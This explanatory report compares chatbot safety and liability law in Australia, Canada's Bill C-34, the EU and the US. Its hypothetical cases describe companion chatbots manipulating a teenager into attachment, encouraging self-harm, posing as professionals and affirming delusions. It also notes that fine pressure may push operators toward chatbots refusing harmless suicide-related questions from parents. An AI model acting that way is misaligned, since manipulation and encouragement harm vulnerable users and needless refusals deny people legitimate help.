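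The draft also strengthens older takedown powers. For example, when someone has complained to a service about cyberbullying of a child, eSafety can step in after 24 hours instead of 48. If somebody reposts material that eSafety has already ordered a service to remove, eSafety can order its removal again without a new complaint, even if the new version is cropped or edited.

Australia is therefore keeping notice-and-takedown and adding a systems duty. Rys Farthing recommended this in evidence to an earlier Senate inquiry, saying that the two approaches "can go hand in hand", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. Takedown remains useful when a user posts an AI-generated image.

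### What changed in the Senate

No party has a majority in the Senate, and the opposition Coalition opposed the bill, so the government needed the Greens' support. It made a deal with them on 24 November. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 the next day, and the House agreed to the final version by 97 to 43. Sarah Hanson-Young, who negotiated for the Greens, was also deputy chair of the committee that had just examined the bill.

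The biggest change was a right to sue. Individuals and groups will be able to take a company to court for breaching its duty of care, and a separate complaints body will offer a faster route. Tina Popa, a senior lecturer in law at RMIT University, said in a university media release that the original plan had concentrated on preventing harm and gave people no dedicated way to get compensation afterwards. Australia has decided to include both prevention and compensation, whereas Woods and Perrin left individual claims out of their scheme.

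Under the new right, chatbot users will not have to persuade a judge that an AI company owes them a duty of care, as they would in an ordinary negligence claim, because Parliament has already imposed one. They will presumably still have to prove breach and causation, and causation will often be the hard part. Group claims may help. One family cannot easily tell whether a chatbot made their son's depression worse, but a hundred families with similar stories could show a pattern and share the cost of expert witnesses.

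The Senate also raised the maximum fine. It was A$109.2 million in the government's bill, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. Reports of the new maximum differ. ABC News says the Greens' amendments raised it to 5% of global revenue, while Stan gives it as A$109 million "or up to 5% of global revenue".

The difference matters only for companies with revenue below about A$2.2 billion, where 5% of revenue is less than A$109.2 million. Many companion chatbot operators are far below that level. If 5% is the only limit, a companion chatbot company with revenue of A$20 million could be fined at most A$1 million. If the limit is whichever amount is greater, the same company could be fined up to A$109.2 million, which would put it out of business. A company with A$40 billion in revenue could be fined up to A$2 billion either way.

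Wells pointed out that 5% is between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%. It is half the UK's 10%. She also noted that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

### When it starts and what it replaces

In the September draft, the takedown powers begin the day after royal assent, the formal step that makes a bill law, and the duty of care begins 12 months after assent. Stan reports the same one-year delay for the law as passed, so the duty should start around the end of 2027. People will not be able to sue under it for anything a chatbot does before then.

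According to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, the duty replaces the existing online content scheme, with its industry codes and standards, and the non-binding Basic Online Safety Expectations. Some of the codes already applied to companion chatbots, including rules that took effect in March 2026 to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children. The draft repeals the codes on the day the duty begins, so companion chatbots should have no gap in coverage.

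A general duty is harder to follow and enforce than a code, which lists steps that a regulator can check. Under the duty, a company has to work out for itself what is reasonably practicable, and eSafety has to show that it got this wrong. A general duty deals better with problems that nobody foresaw when the codes were written, and with AI there will be many. But a small operator that wants to behave well might prefer a list of steps, while a large one with good lawyers might prefer to argue over what is reasonably practicable. Clear guidance from eSafety before the end of 2027 would help small operators see what to do and leave large ones less to argue about.

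### Is the duty too light or too heavy?

Davis thinks the draft duty is too light. A general duty is supposed to cover whatever risks a company's systems create, but the draft ties the duty to a fixed list of harmful material, entirely for adults and partly for children. He expects companies to respond by taking down more content, since that is the most obvious way to protect people from it, and to leave their systems much as they are. He also doubts that the duty will cover risks to elections, media freedom or free expression, which the EU's Digital Services Act covers.

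His argument about takedown is weaker for chatbots, because an operator can protect users from harmful replies only by changing the system that writes them, either by training it differently or by filtering its output. Even a duty written entirely in terms of content becomes a duty about design when applied to a chatbot. His argument about scope is as strong for AI as for anything else. If chatbots harm adults in a way that is not on the list, for example by feeding delusions, the duty may not apply until Parliament or a minister adds that harm.

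Other critics think the law goes too far. The Liberal Party of Australia objected in *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* that the September draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and left too much to the communications minister. David Brat, the US ambassador, said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that the law would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies". The Senate committee's report records concerns about the burden of risk assessments.

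The complaint about cost is probably weakest for the big AI companies. They already test their models for many of these harms, and much of their compliance work for Europe or the UK will be useful in Australia. The Rickard review predicted that a duty of care would lower costs for international companies by bringing Australia into line with other countries. A small Australian operator has no such work to reuse. The complaint about speech deserves more attention, because an operator that faces a fine of 5% of its revenue if its chatbot says too much, but no penalty if it refuses to answer, has a good reason to make it refuse any question that mentions suicide, including one from a parent who wants to know the warning signs.

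Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. By then the duty would have been in force for about a year at most, which leaves eSafety little time to investigate an AI company and take it to court.

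## What would Canada's Bill C-34 require of chatbot operators?

Canada's Bill C-34 would create a separate legal category for chatbots, with its own duties. Operators would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or manipulate users, and interrupt any conversation in which a user talks about suicide or plans to seriously hurt someone. The bill is not law yet. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in early December 2026, and regulations will set many of the details later.

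Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create two laws: the Digital Safety Act, which contains the duties, and the Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, which sets up a regulator. Most of the public argument has been about a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which does not apply to chatbots. Miller explained the difference by calling chatbots an "evolving playing field", according to *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed.

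### What changed from Bill C-63

Bill C-34 is the government's third attempt at an online harms law. A 2021 consultation failed, and Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election. Bill C-63 covered services whose main purpose was communication between users, so it excluded standalone chatbots, much as the UK's Act excludes some chatbots.

Michael Geist, a professor of internet law at the University of Ottawa, compares Bill C-34 with the earlier Bill C-63 in *Everything All At Once* (2026). C-34 keeps the core of C-63, a "duty to act responsibly" that requires social media companies to assess and reduce the risk of seven kinds of harmful content. The government dropped the changes to criminal and human rights law that had dominated debate on C-63, added the age limit and the chatbot rules, and merged three planned public bodies into one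 Commission.

### Which chatbots would it cover?

Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, quotes the definition in *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026). A chatbot service is an AI system that meets five conditions:

- It communicates over the internet.
- The public in Canada can reach it through a website or app.
- It holds conversations in ordinary language and adapts its human-like replies to what the user says.
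- It is capable of simulating "a sustained human-like relationship" over several exchanges or sessions, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.
- Nobody has fully scripted its replies in advance.

As Geist points out, the fourth condition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its purpose, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet it, even if their operators sold them as tools for office work. The bill excludes systems that "exclusively serve a purpose specified in the regulations", but those regulations do not exist yet. If cabinet listed customer service, a bank's assistant that only answers questions about accounts would be exempt, but a general assistant that people mostly use for spreadsheets would not, because they can also use it for companionship.

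Even if a chatbot meets all five conditions, its operator has duties only if the service is "regulated". According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, a service is regulated if it passes a user threshold that cabinet will set or if cabinet designates it. The operator of a very risky companion chatbot with a few thousand users could therefore have no duties unless cabinet designated it.

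Some AI products fall outside the category. A nudify app with an upload button and no conversation is not a chatbot. Cabinet could bring it into a third category, "online services", if it decided that such apps pose a significant risk of harm to children, but that category carries much lighter duties. AI toys are another gap. The blogger arcanistzed notes that the definition mentions only websites and applications, while a child who talks to a plush toy or a learning robot is using a device. A toy that works through a phone app might still qualify.

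| Duty | Social media | Chatbots | Other online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in child-safety features, and check ages for pornography | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a digital safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce the risk of harmful content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep out under-16s | If cabinet lists the service | No | No |
| Remove CSAM and non-consensual intimate images within 24 hours | Yes | No | No |
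| Interrupt conversations in a crisis | No | Yes | No |
| Reduce harmful behaviour by the service itself | No | Yes | No |

### Harmful content

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* divides the chatbot version of the duty to act responsibly into three parts, covering harmful content, crises and harmful behaviour. Under section 49, operators must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content to a user. The bill uses the same seven categories for chatbots as for social media:

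- intimate images shared without the person's consent, including realistic AI-generated ones
- child sexual abuse material, and content that harms a survivor again, for example by identifying them as the child in an old image
- material that leads children to harm themselves
- bullying of a child
- content that stirs up hatred
- incitement to violence
- terrorist and violent extremist material

This would close some of the gaps in UK law. The third category includes content that advocates or counsels disordered eating and could, in context, cause a child to develop an eating disorder. That would probably cover a standalone chatbot giving the 14-year-old tips on hiding an eating disorder. The operator would also have a duty in the case of the man who wants a nude picture of his colleague. If a regulated chatbot can produce a realistic image of her, and it is reasonable to suspect that she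 does not consent, the operator would have to reduce that risk. In the UK, the operator of a standalone app would only have to check that the man is an adult.

Other definitions fit chatbots badly because they were written with people in mind. Content counts as bullying only if there is reason to suspect that its purpose is to threaten, intimidate or humiliate a child. If a chatbot insults a 12-year-old during a role-play, the operator could argue that nobody intended to humiliate her. If a classmate asks the chatbot to write insults that he can send her, the purpose is clear, but the chatbot has communicated the insults to him, not to her.

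### Crises

Section 51 protects adults as well as children. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human. Geist calls this requirement the direct answer to the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

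If a man tells a chatbot at three in the morning that he is thinking of killing himself, the chatbot has to break off and direct him to a crisis line where someone will answer. The operator would not comply by adding a phone number to the end of an otherwise normal reply, or by referring him to a clinic that opens at nine. If he says instead that he is going to stab his brother, the appropriate service is less obvious, because many crisis lines mainly serve people who might hurt themselves.

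The trigger is wide enough to cover many people who mention suicidal thoughts but are in no immediate danger, and some of them may take an abrupt interruption as a rejection. The section sets no length for the interruption, so an operator could perhaps have the chatbot show the number, wait for the user to acknowledge it, and then continue the conversation.

Section 51 is also worded more strictly than the rest of the duty. It calls for measures that cause the interruption, whereas sections 49 and 53 call for measures "adequate" to reduce a risk. On a literal reading, an operator would be in breach whenever its software missed a message, though the bill's due diligence defence would probably protect an operator that had taken proper care. Section 51 does not require anyone to call the police, but operators must disclose any criteria they have for doing so.

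### Harmful behaviour

Section 53 deals with how the chatbot acts towards the user. Operators must take adequate measures to reduce the risk of four behaviours, and the government can add more by regulation:

- posing as a human in a way likely to mislead users, or otherwise deceiving them about being an AI
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, and giving advice that people could reasonably be expected to rely on
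- using manipulative techniques to encourage an emotional attachment, in a way that may lead the user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality
- encouraging self-harm, suicide, or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone

The rule on professionals is about deception. It covers a chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist and tells a user to stop taking his medication, but not one that gives the same dangerous advice without claiming any qualification.

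The rule on attachment resembles Australia's emotional-intimacy amendment, but it protects adults too. A companion chatbot that tells a lonely man of 40 that it will be sad if he goes out could breach the Canadian rule but not the Australian one. The Canadian rule, however, applies only if the chatbot uses manipulative techniques. If he spends six hours a day with it because he enjoys its company, the rule probably does not apply. As arcanistzed points out, an operator may have to look at a user's relationship with the chatbot across many conversations to comply, which is technically harder and more intrusive than checking one reply.

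The bill only partly covers sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. For example, a chatbot that assures a deluded user that his neighbours are spying on him may not be encouraging any attachment to itself. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, thinks the government will have to go further on sycophancy, Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The other advocate in the article, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said that the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on how the details are worked out.

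### The Commission and safety plans

Cabinet would appoint the Digital Safety Commission's three to five full-time members for renewable terms of up to five years. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) lists the commission's powers, which include summoning witnesses, holding hearings, issuing guidelines and ordering companies to comply. The Federal Court could enforce those orders.

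Each regulated chatbot operator would have to send the Commission a digital safety plan and publish it. The plan would have to assess the risks of harmful content and behaviour, describe the operator's safety measures and how well they work, and give the number and type of user reports. It would also have to include an inventory of the data used to prepare it, and researchers accredited by the Commission could ask for access to that data. Operators would also have to give users an easy way to report problems and a contact person to hear their concerns.

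A user who thinks a chatbot has behaved harmfully could write to the Commission, but the formal complaints process, which can end in a takedown order, covers only social media. Unlike Australia's current law, the bill does not create a general right to sue. The safety plans might still help people who sue under other laws. DLA Piper warns companies that a published plan could become a roadmap for class actions if its measures prove inadequate. This gives operators a reason to write vaguely, so how specific the plans are will depend largely on how much detail the Commission demands.

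### Penalties

For most breaches, the Commission could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum would be C$1.2 billion for a company with C$40 billion in annual revenue, and C$10 million, or half its annual revenue, for a company with C$20 million. Each day that a breach continues counts as a separate violation.

Offences would include disobeying a Commission order and misleading an inspector. After a conviction on indictment, the more serious procedure, a court could fine the operator up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Individuals would face fines of up to C$50,000, and nobody could go to prison.

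Geist notes that the government has roughly halved the maximums since Bill C-63, which set them at 6% of revenue for penalties and 8% for the top offence. He suspects it wanted to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. For penalties, the cut helps only companies with revenue above about C$167 million, because the C$10 million alternative is the same in both bills.

### Is online harms law the wrong tool for private chats?

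Before the government introduced the bill, Canadian experts disagreed about whether such a law should cover chatbots. In March, Geist (2026) argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that it should not. The earlier Bill C-63 was meant to stop harmful posts from reaching large audiences, and a chatbot conversation has no audience. He thought it was closer to a private message, which C-63 deliberately excluded. C-63 also did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material, whereas a company can hardly spot a dangerous chatbot user without analysing private conversations. He preferred a separate law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

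In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes argued instead that the core of C-63 should apply to consumer chatbots, including risk assessments, published safety measures and independent enforcement. They said that American companies were making safety decisions alone and that no Canadian regulator had the power to examine those decisions. In *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0*, Owen added that chatbots needed their own duties, because social media mostly spreads existing harmful content while chatbots generate new harmful content. He would "regulate the harness, not the model", meaning that duties should apply to products that companies offer to consumers, and not to research or model development.

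The two sides agree more than this suggests, since Owen and Hayes also warned against starting with compulsory reporting, which they thought raised privacy problems and neglected design. They mainly disagree about whether a chatbot conversation is like an email, and Owen has the better argument. An email provider carries messages that other people write, but a chatbot operator's own product generates half the conversation. The operator can do a lot to make that half safer by training and testing the model, without reading anyone's chats.

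Geist's objection is much stronger against the crisis duty, which depends on what the user says. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that software cannot find the conversations that meet the threshold without examining a vast number that do not. That is true, and it is hard to reconcile with the bill's assurance that operators need not search proactively for harmful content. The software already has to process every message to answer it, so it could interrupt a conversation without any employee seeing what was said. But operators must keep records showing that they comply, and a log of which users mentioned suicide would be extremely sensitive.

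When the bill appeared in June, Geist called its chatbot duties reasonable and similar to those in new California and New York laws. His main complaint about the duties later became that nobody could tell which chatbots they covered.

### Fifty decisions for later

That complaint is part of a wider one about how much the bill leaves undecided. In *The Law to Be Named Later* (2026), Geist counted 50 key decisions left to cabinet or to a Commission that does not yet exist. He later assigned 19 of them to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. For chatbots, the open questions include the user threshold, the exempt purposes and the safety features that operators must build in for children.

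The government says a regulator should work out the rules. Geist (2026) reports in *Regulator First, Rules Later* that when an MP asked what standards a social media platform would have to meet to avoid the age limit, Miller replied that the way to protect children was to have a regulator that could write such guidelines. Another government member said that settling everything in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long.

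The government has a good case for leaving the details of technical measures out of the statute, because chatbots change too fast for Parliament to specify filters or memory limits there. Owen also wanted the regulator to write that kind of detail. The case for leaving the bill's coverage open is weaker. Parliament could set a user threshold and list the exempt purposes now, with a power to update them, so that a small company would know whether it had to prepare.

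### The committee stage

The House of Commons began its main debate on the bill on 21 October and then sent it to the heritage committee. The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained on 5 December, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. Miller told the committee that he was "open to amendments". The government has a majority, so changes are unlikely to pass without his support.

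Most of the proposals from witnesses and MPs are about social media. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), his testimony of 1 December, Geist asked the committee to remove the age limit. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary would delay it until the Commission can review companies' safety plans. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes a digital rights group's request for a more independent Commission and safety plans that protect users' rights. Miller has said he is interested in adding large gaming platforms such as Roblox.

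Two proposed changes to the bill could affect chatbot operators. Laidlaw wants it to state that safety plans must address addictive design, among other things. If that applied to chatbots, an operator might have to explain publicly why its companion chatbot ends every message with a question. The Conservatives want to replace the bill's definition of hateful content with the narrower one in criminal law, which would reduce what chatbot operators have to guard against. Department of Justice Canada's constitutional review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression among the rights the bill affects.

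Outside the committee, arcanistzed has proposed amendments for chatbots. They would extend the chatbot category to toys and other devices. They would also list what the Commission must consider when it decides whether an operator's measures are adequate, including how far the operator controls the underlying model. The bill already has such a list for social media companies' measures against harmful content, so the lack of one for chatbots looks like an oversight that the committee could easily fix.

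The duties would take effect on dates chosen by cabinet, not automatically when the bill passes. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who said the government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, chatbot operators might not see those rules until well into 2028.

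## How does European Union law make AI companies answer for harmful content?

The EU splits AI companies' responsibility for harmful content across three laws and has no single duty of care for chatbots. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. The AI Act bans certain AI practices, including, since 2 December 2026, selling an image generator without reasonable safeguards against fake nudes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation from the company that made it.

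Each law has its own test, so a chatbot can fall outside one law and still be covered by another. Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks every night for four months to a companion chatbot that plays her boyfriend. It tells her that her friends are tired of her, and it pleads with her to stay when she tries to log off. When she writes that she wants to hurt herself, it encourages her. She injures herself badly, and a psychiatrist diagnoses severe depression. The chatbot has its own app, cannot search the web and has 200,000 users in the EU.

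### Why chatbots fit the Digital Services Act badly

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers intermediary services, meaning companies that transmit, store or help people find other people's content. Article 6 gives companies that store users' content the usual notice-and-takedown protection from liability. Article 8 bars any general obligation on intermediary services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity.

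A chatbot's operator can hardly claim Article 6 protection for its replies. But the DSA's duties depend on the same categories as its protections, so an operator outside those categories escapes the duties too. Article 8 is harder to apply because a photograph that a user uploads is content the operator stores for the user, while a picture the chatbot makes from it is the operator's own product. An authority could probably order an operator to check every image its system generates, but not to search every photograph its users have stored.

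The heaviest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental well-being. Harm to mental well-being is the category that best fits chatbots, since a private conversation can damage someone's mental health even if no content spreads to other people.

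### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings. The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Commission had by then designated 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT appears to be the only standalone chatbot among them.

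ChatGPT was hard to classify as a search engine because it writes answers, whereas a traditional search engine lists links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that this difference should not matter, because the DSA's definition should depend on what a service does for its users. The definition's wording supports this argument, since it allows results "in any format". *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at The Future Society, a think tank, described ChatGPT as a mix of search engine and platform, partly because it hosts custom applications. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission accepted that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" but classified it as a search engine.

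That leaves open how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, but many conversations don't use it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, who work at the legal consultancy AWO, note that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. They compare this to Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not the messaging. However, Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems", and they think the chat function may qualify as one.

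A risk assessment of ChatGPT under European Union law should cover both the replies that use web search and those that come from the model alone. ChatGPT can switch between the two from one reply to the next, often without the user noticing. An assessment that covered only the search replies would miss most of the conversations in which a teenager might come to harm. The UK's Online Safety Act has the same weakness.

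A chatbot inside a larger service can come under the DSA without its own designation. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes the Commission as saying that large AI models could be covered if a designated service integrates them. Grok, which is built into X, is already under investigation on that basis. Standalone assistants other than ChatGPT that search the web could also be designated if they reach 45 million users.

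The girl's chatbot is far too small for Articles 34 and 35 to apply, and since it only generates its own replies, it may not be an intermediary service. If the app let users publish characters for other people to talk to, it would be hosting those characters for the public, which would make it an online platform. Article 28 would then require it to ensure a high level of safety for minors. But the DSA exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million from that duty, and many companion apps are that small.

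### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act applies regardless of how many users a system has. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that manipulate people and AI systems that exploit them, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

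The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. It protects adults as well as children. However, manipulative techniques have to be "purposefully" manipulative. If a chatbot pleaded with a lonely girl to stay online, which looks manipulative, its operator could reply that nobody designed it to plead and that it had learned to do so from romantic fiction in its training data.

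The ban on exploitation covers systems that distort a person's behaviour by taking advantage of a vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It probably fits the girl's case better because it does not require a manipulative technique. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited her age, and not just that she was young. Internal documents could settle this, for instance if they showed that the operator had measured how much longer teenagers stayed when the chatbot pleaded with them not to leave. The European Commission has published guidelines on these bans, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

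A national authority would probably handle her case. The Commission's AI Office supervises an AI product if the same corporate group built both the product and its underlying model, or if the product is a very large platform or search engine or part of one. Most small companion apps run on another company's model, so they don't meet the first condition.

The maximum fine for breaking a ban in Article 5 of the Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so an operator with €5 million in turnover could be fined at most €350,000. Canada's bill would allow a far larger penalty against a company of that size.

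Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This rule would not have helped the girl, who already knew that her boyfriend was a chatbot.

### The ban on nudification apps

The newest bans cover AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Parliament and Council added them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

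A company may not put a system on the EU market if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if two conditions are met. First, the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the company observes or hears about.

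The second part of the ban is, in effect, a systems duty. A company must respond when it learns of a way around its filters. The regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. A company that doesn't improve its filters may therefore fall out of compliance as other companies improve theirs.

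The EU ban covers general-purpose tools, which the British offence and the Australian takedown power mostly do not. If the man with his colleague's photograph uses a popular image generator with weak filters, the generator's owner could be in breach of the ban. The man would not be in breach if he used it at home for his own purposes, because the AI Act's obligations on users exclude purely personal activity, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Whether he committed a crime depends on national law.

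The ban on intimate images is narrow, and the regulation's preamble explains where it stops:

| What the man asks for | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude picture of his colleague, without her consent | Yes |
| The same picture, with her explicit consent | No |
| A realistic picture of her in a bikini | No, because it shows no intimate parts |
| A cartoonish nude of her | No |
| A brighter version of a nude photograph of her | No |
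| A more explicit version of that photograph | Yes |

The most serious gap is that the ban does not cover bikini pictures. Such a picture can humiliate someone nearly as much as a nude, and a company could comply with the ban while its product makes thousands of them. Legislators kept the definition narrow because the ban restricts freedom of expression, and they relied on that narrowness to justify the ban.

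A company that tries to make its own model produce CSAM, to check whether the safeguards work, does not break the regulation's ban if national law recognises a defence for such testing. The protection therefore depends on the law of the country where the testers work.

Companies have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret the rules. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish report, says a consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027. The new bans do not help the girl, because her conversations were all in text. They would matter if the chatbot had turned one of her selfies into a sexual image.

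### What an injured user must prove

Fines under the DSA and the AI Act would not pay for her treatment. To claim that cost, she would need the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the chatbot was already on sale by then, a later change of model might count as a substantial modification and bring it under the new rules.

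The manufacturer is liable regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Unlike in a negligence claim, the girl would not have to show that the operator was careless. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

Her injuries and her depression both clearly count as damage, because the directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health. It also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss on its own, such as savings lost on a chatbot's bad investment advice. Nor does it cover a breach of privacy, so the colleague in the photograph could claim only if the picture made her ill.

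A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt herself should easily fail this test. She may have difficulty proving what it said, and why, if the operator has the records, but if she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs and safety tests.

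The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The operator fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

The second presumption could connect the directive to the AI Act. If a regulator found that the chatbot illegally exploited children, her lawyers could argue that the chatbot did not comply with a safety rule meant to protect her.

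The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The operator can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that she was already severely depressed. But it cannot reduce what it owes her on the ground that bullying by classmates also contributed to the damage.

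The operator's best defence may be that the chatbot gave her information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old law by a newspaper reader who had injured herself by following a printed health tip. The newspaper had mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An operator could argue that a chatbot's reply is no different from that tip. The argument is weak against the girl, because her complaint is about how software behaved towards her over four months, but it is stronger against a user who asks one medical question and gets a wrong answer.

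Her claim also depends on where she lives, because a directive takes effect through national law. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws, but in June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If her country is late, she generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. A court would have to apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

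### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI in ordinary fault-based claims, including for kinds of damage that product liability doesn't cover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

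Members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and nobody calls the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

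Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation, which the AI Act does not provide. But van Sparrentak's comparison overstates this gap, since the Product Liability Directive will treat a chatbot much like a charger when it injures someone. The remaining gap is mostly harm without injury, such as lost money, discrimination or a fake nude that humiliates its subject without making her ill. People who suffer these harms still have to rely on national law and prove fault without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given them. Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI, but product liability does not apply while a model is still in the laboratory.

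## Can AI companies in the United States be held liable for what their chatbots say?

AI companies in the United States can probably be held liable for what their chatbots say, though no court has finally decided the question. Judges have let several lawsuits over chatbots and suicide go ahead, and companies have settled some of them, but none appears to have reached a verdict. Congress has not given chatbot companies a duty of care, but more than ten states have passed chatbot laws, most of which start to apply in 2027.

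Courts and states are deciding this question because Congress has not. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for such a law. State law mostly governs compensation for injuries in the United States, so a family that blames a chatbot for a death sues under rules that state courts developed for cars, medicines and power tools.

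### What Section 230 protects

Websites have stronger protection in the United States than under the notice-and-takedown rules used elsewhere. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider". Suppose somebody falsely claims on a social network that a dentist lost her licence for dealing drugs. The dentist can sue the person who posted the claim, but not the network, even if the network ignored her complaints.

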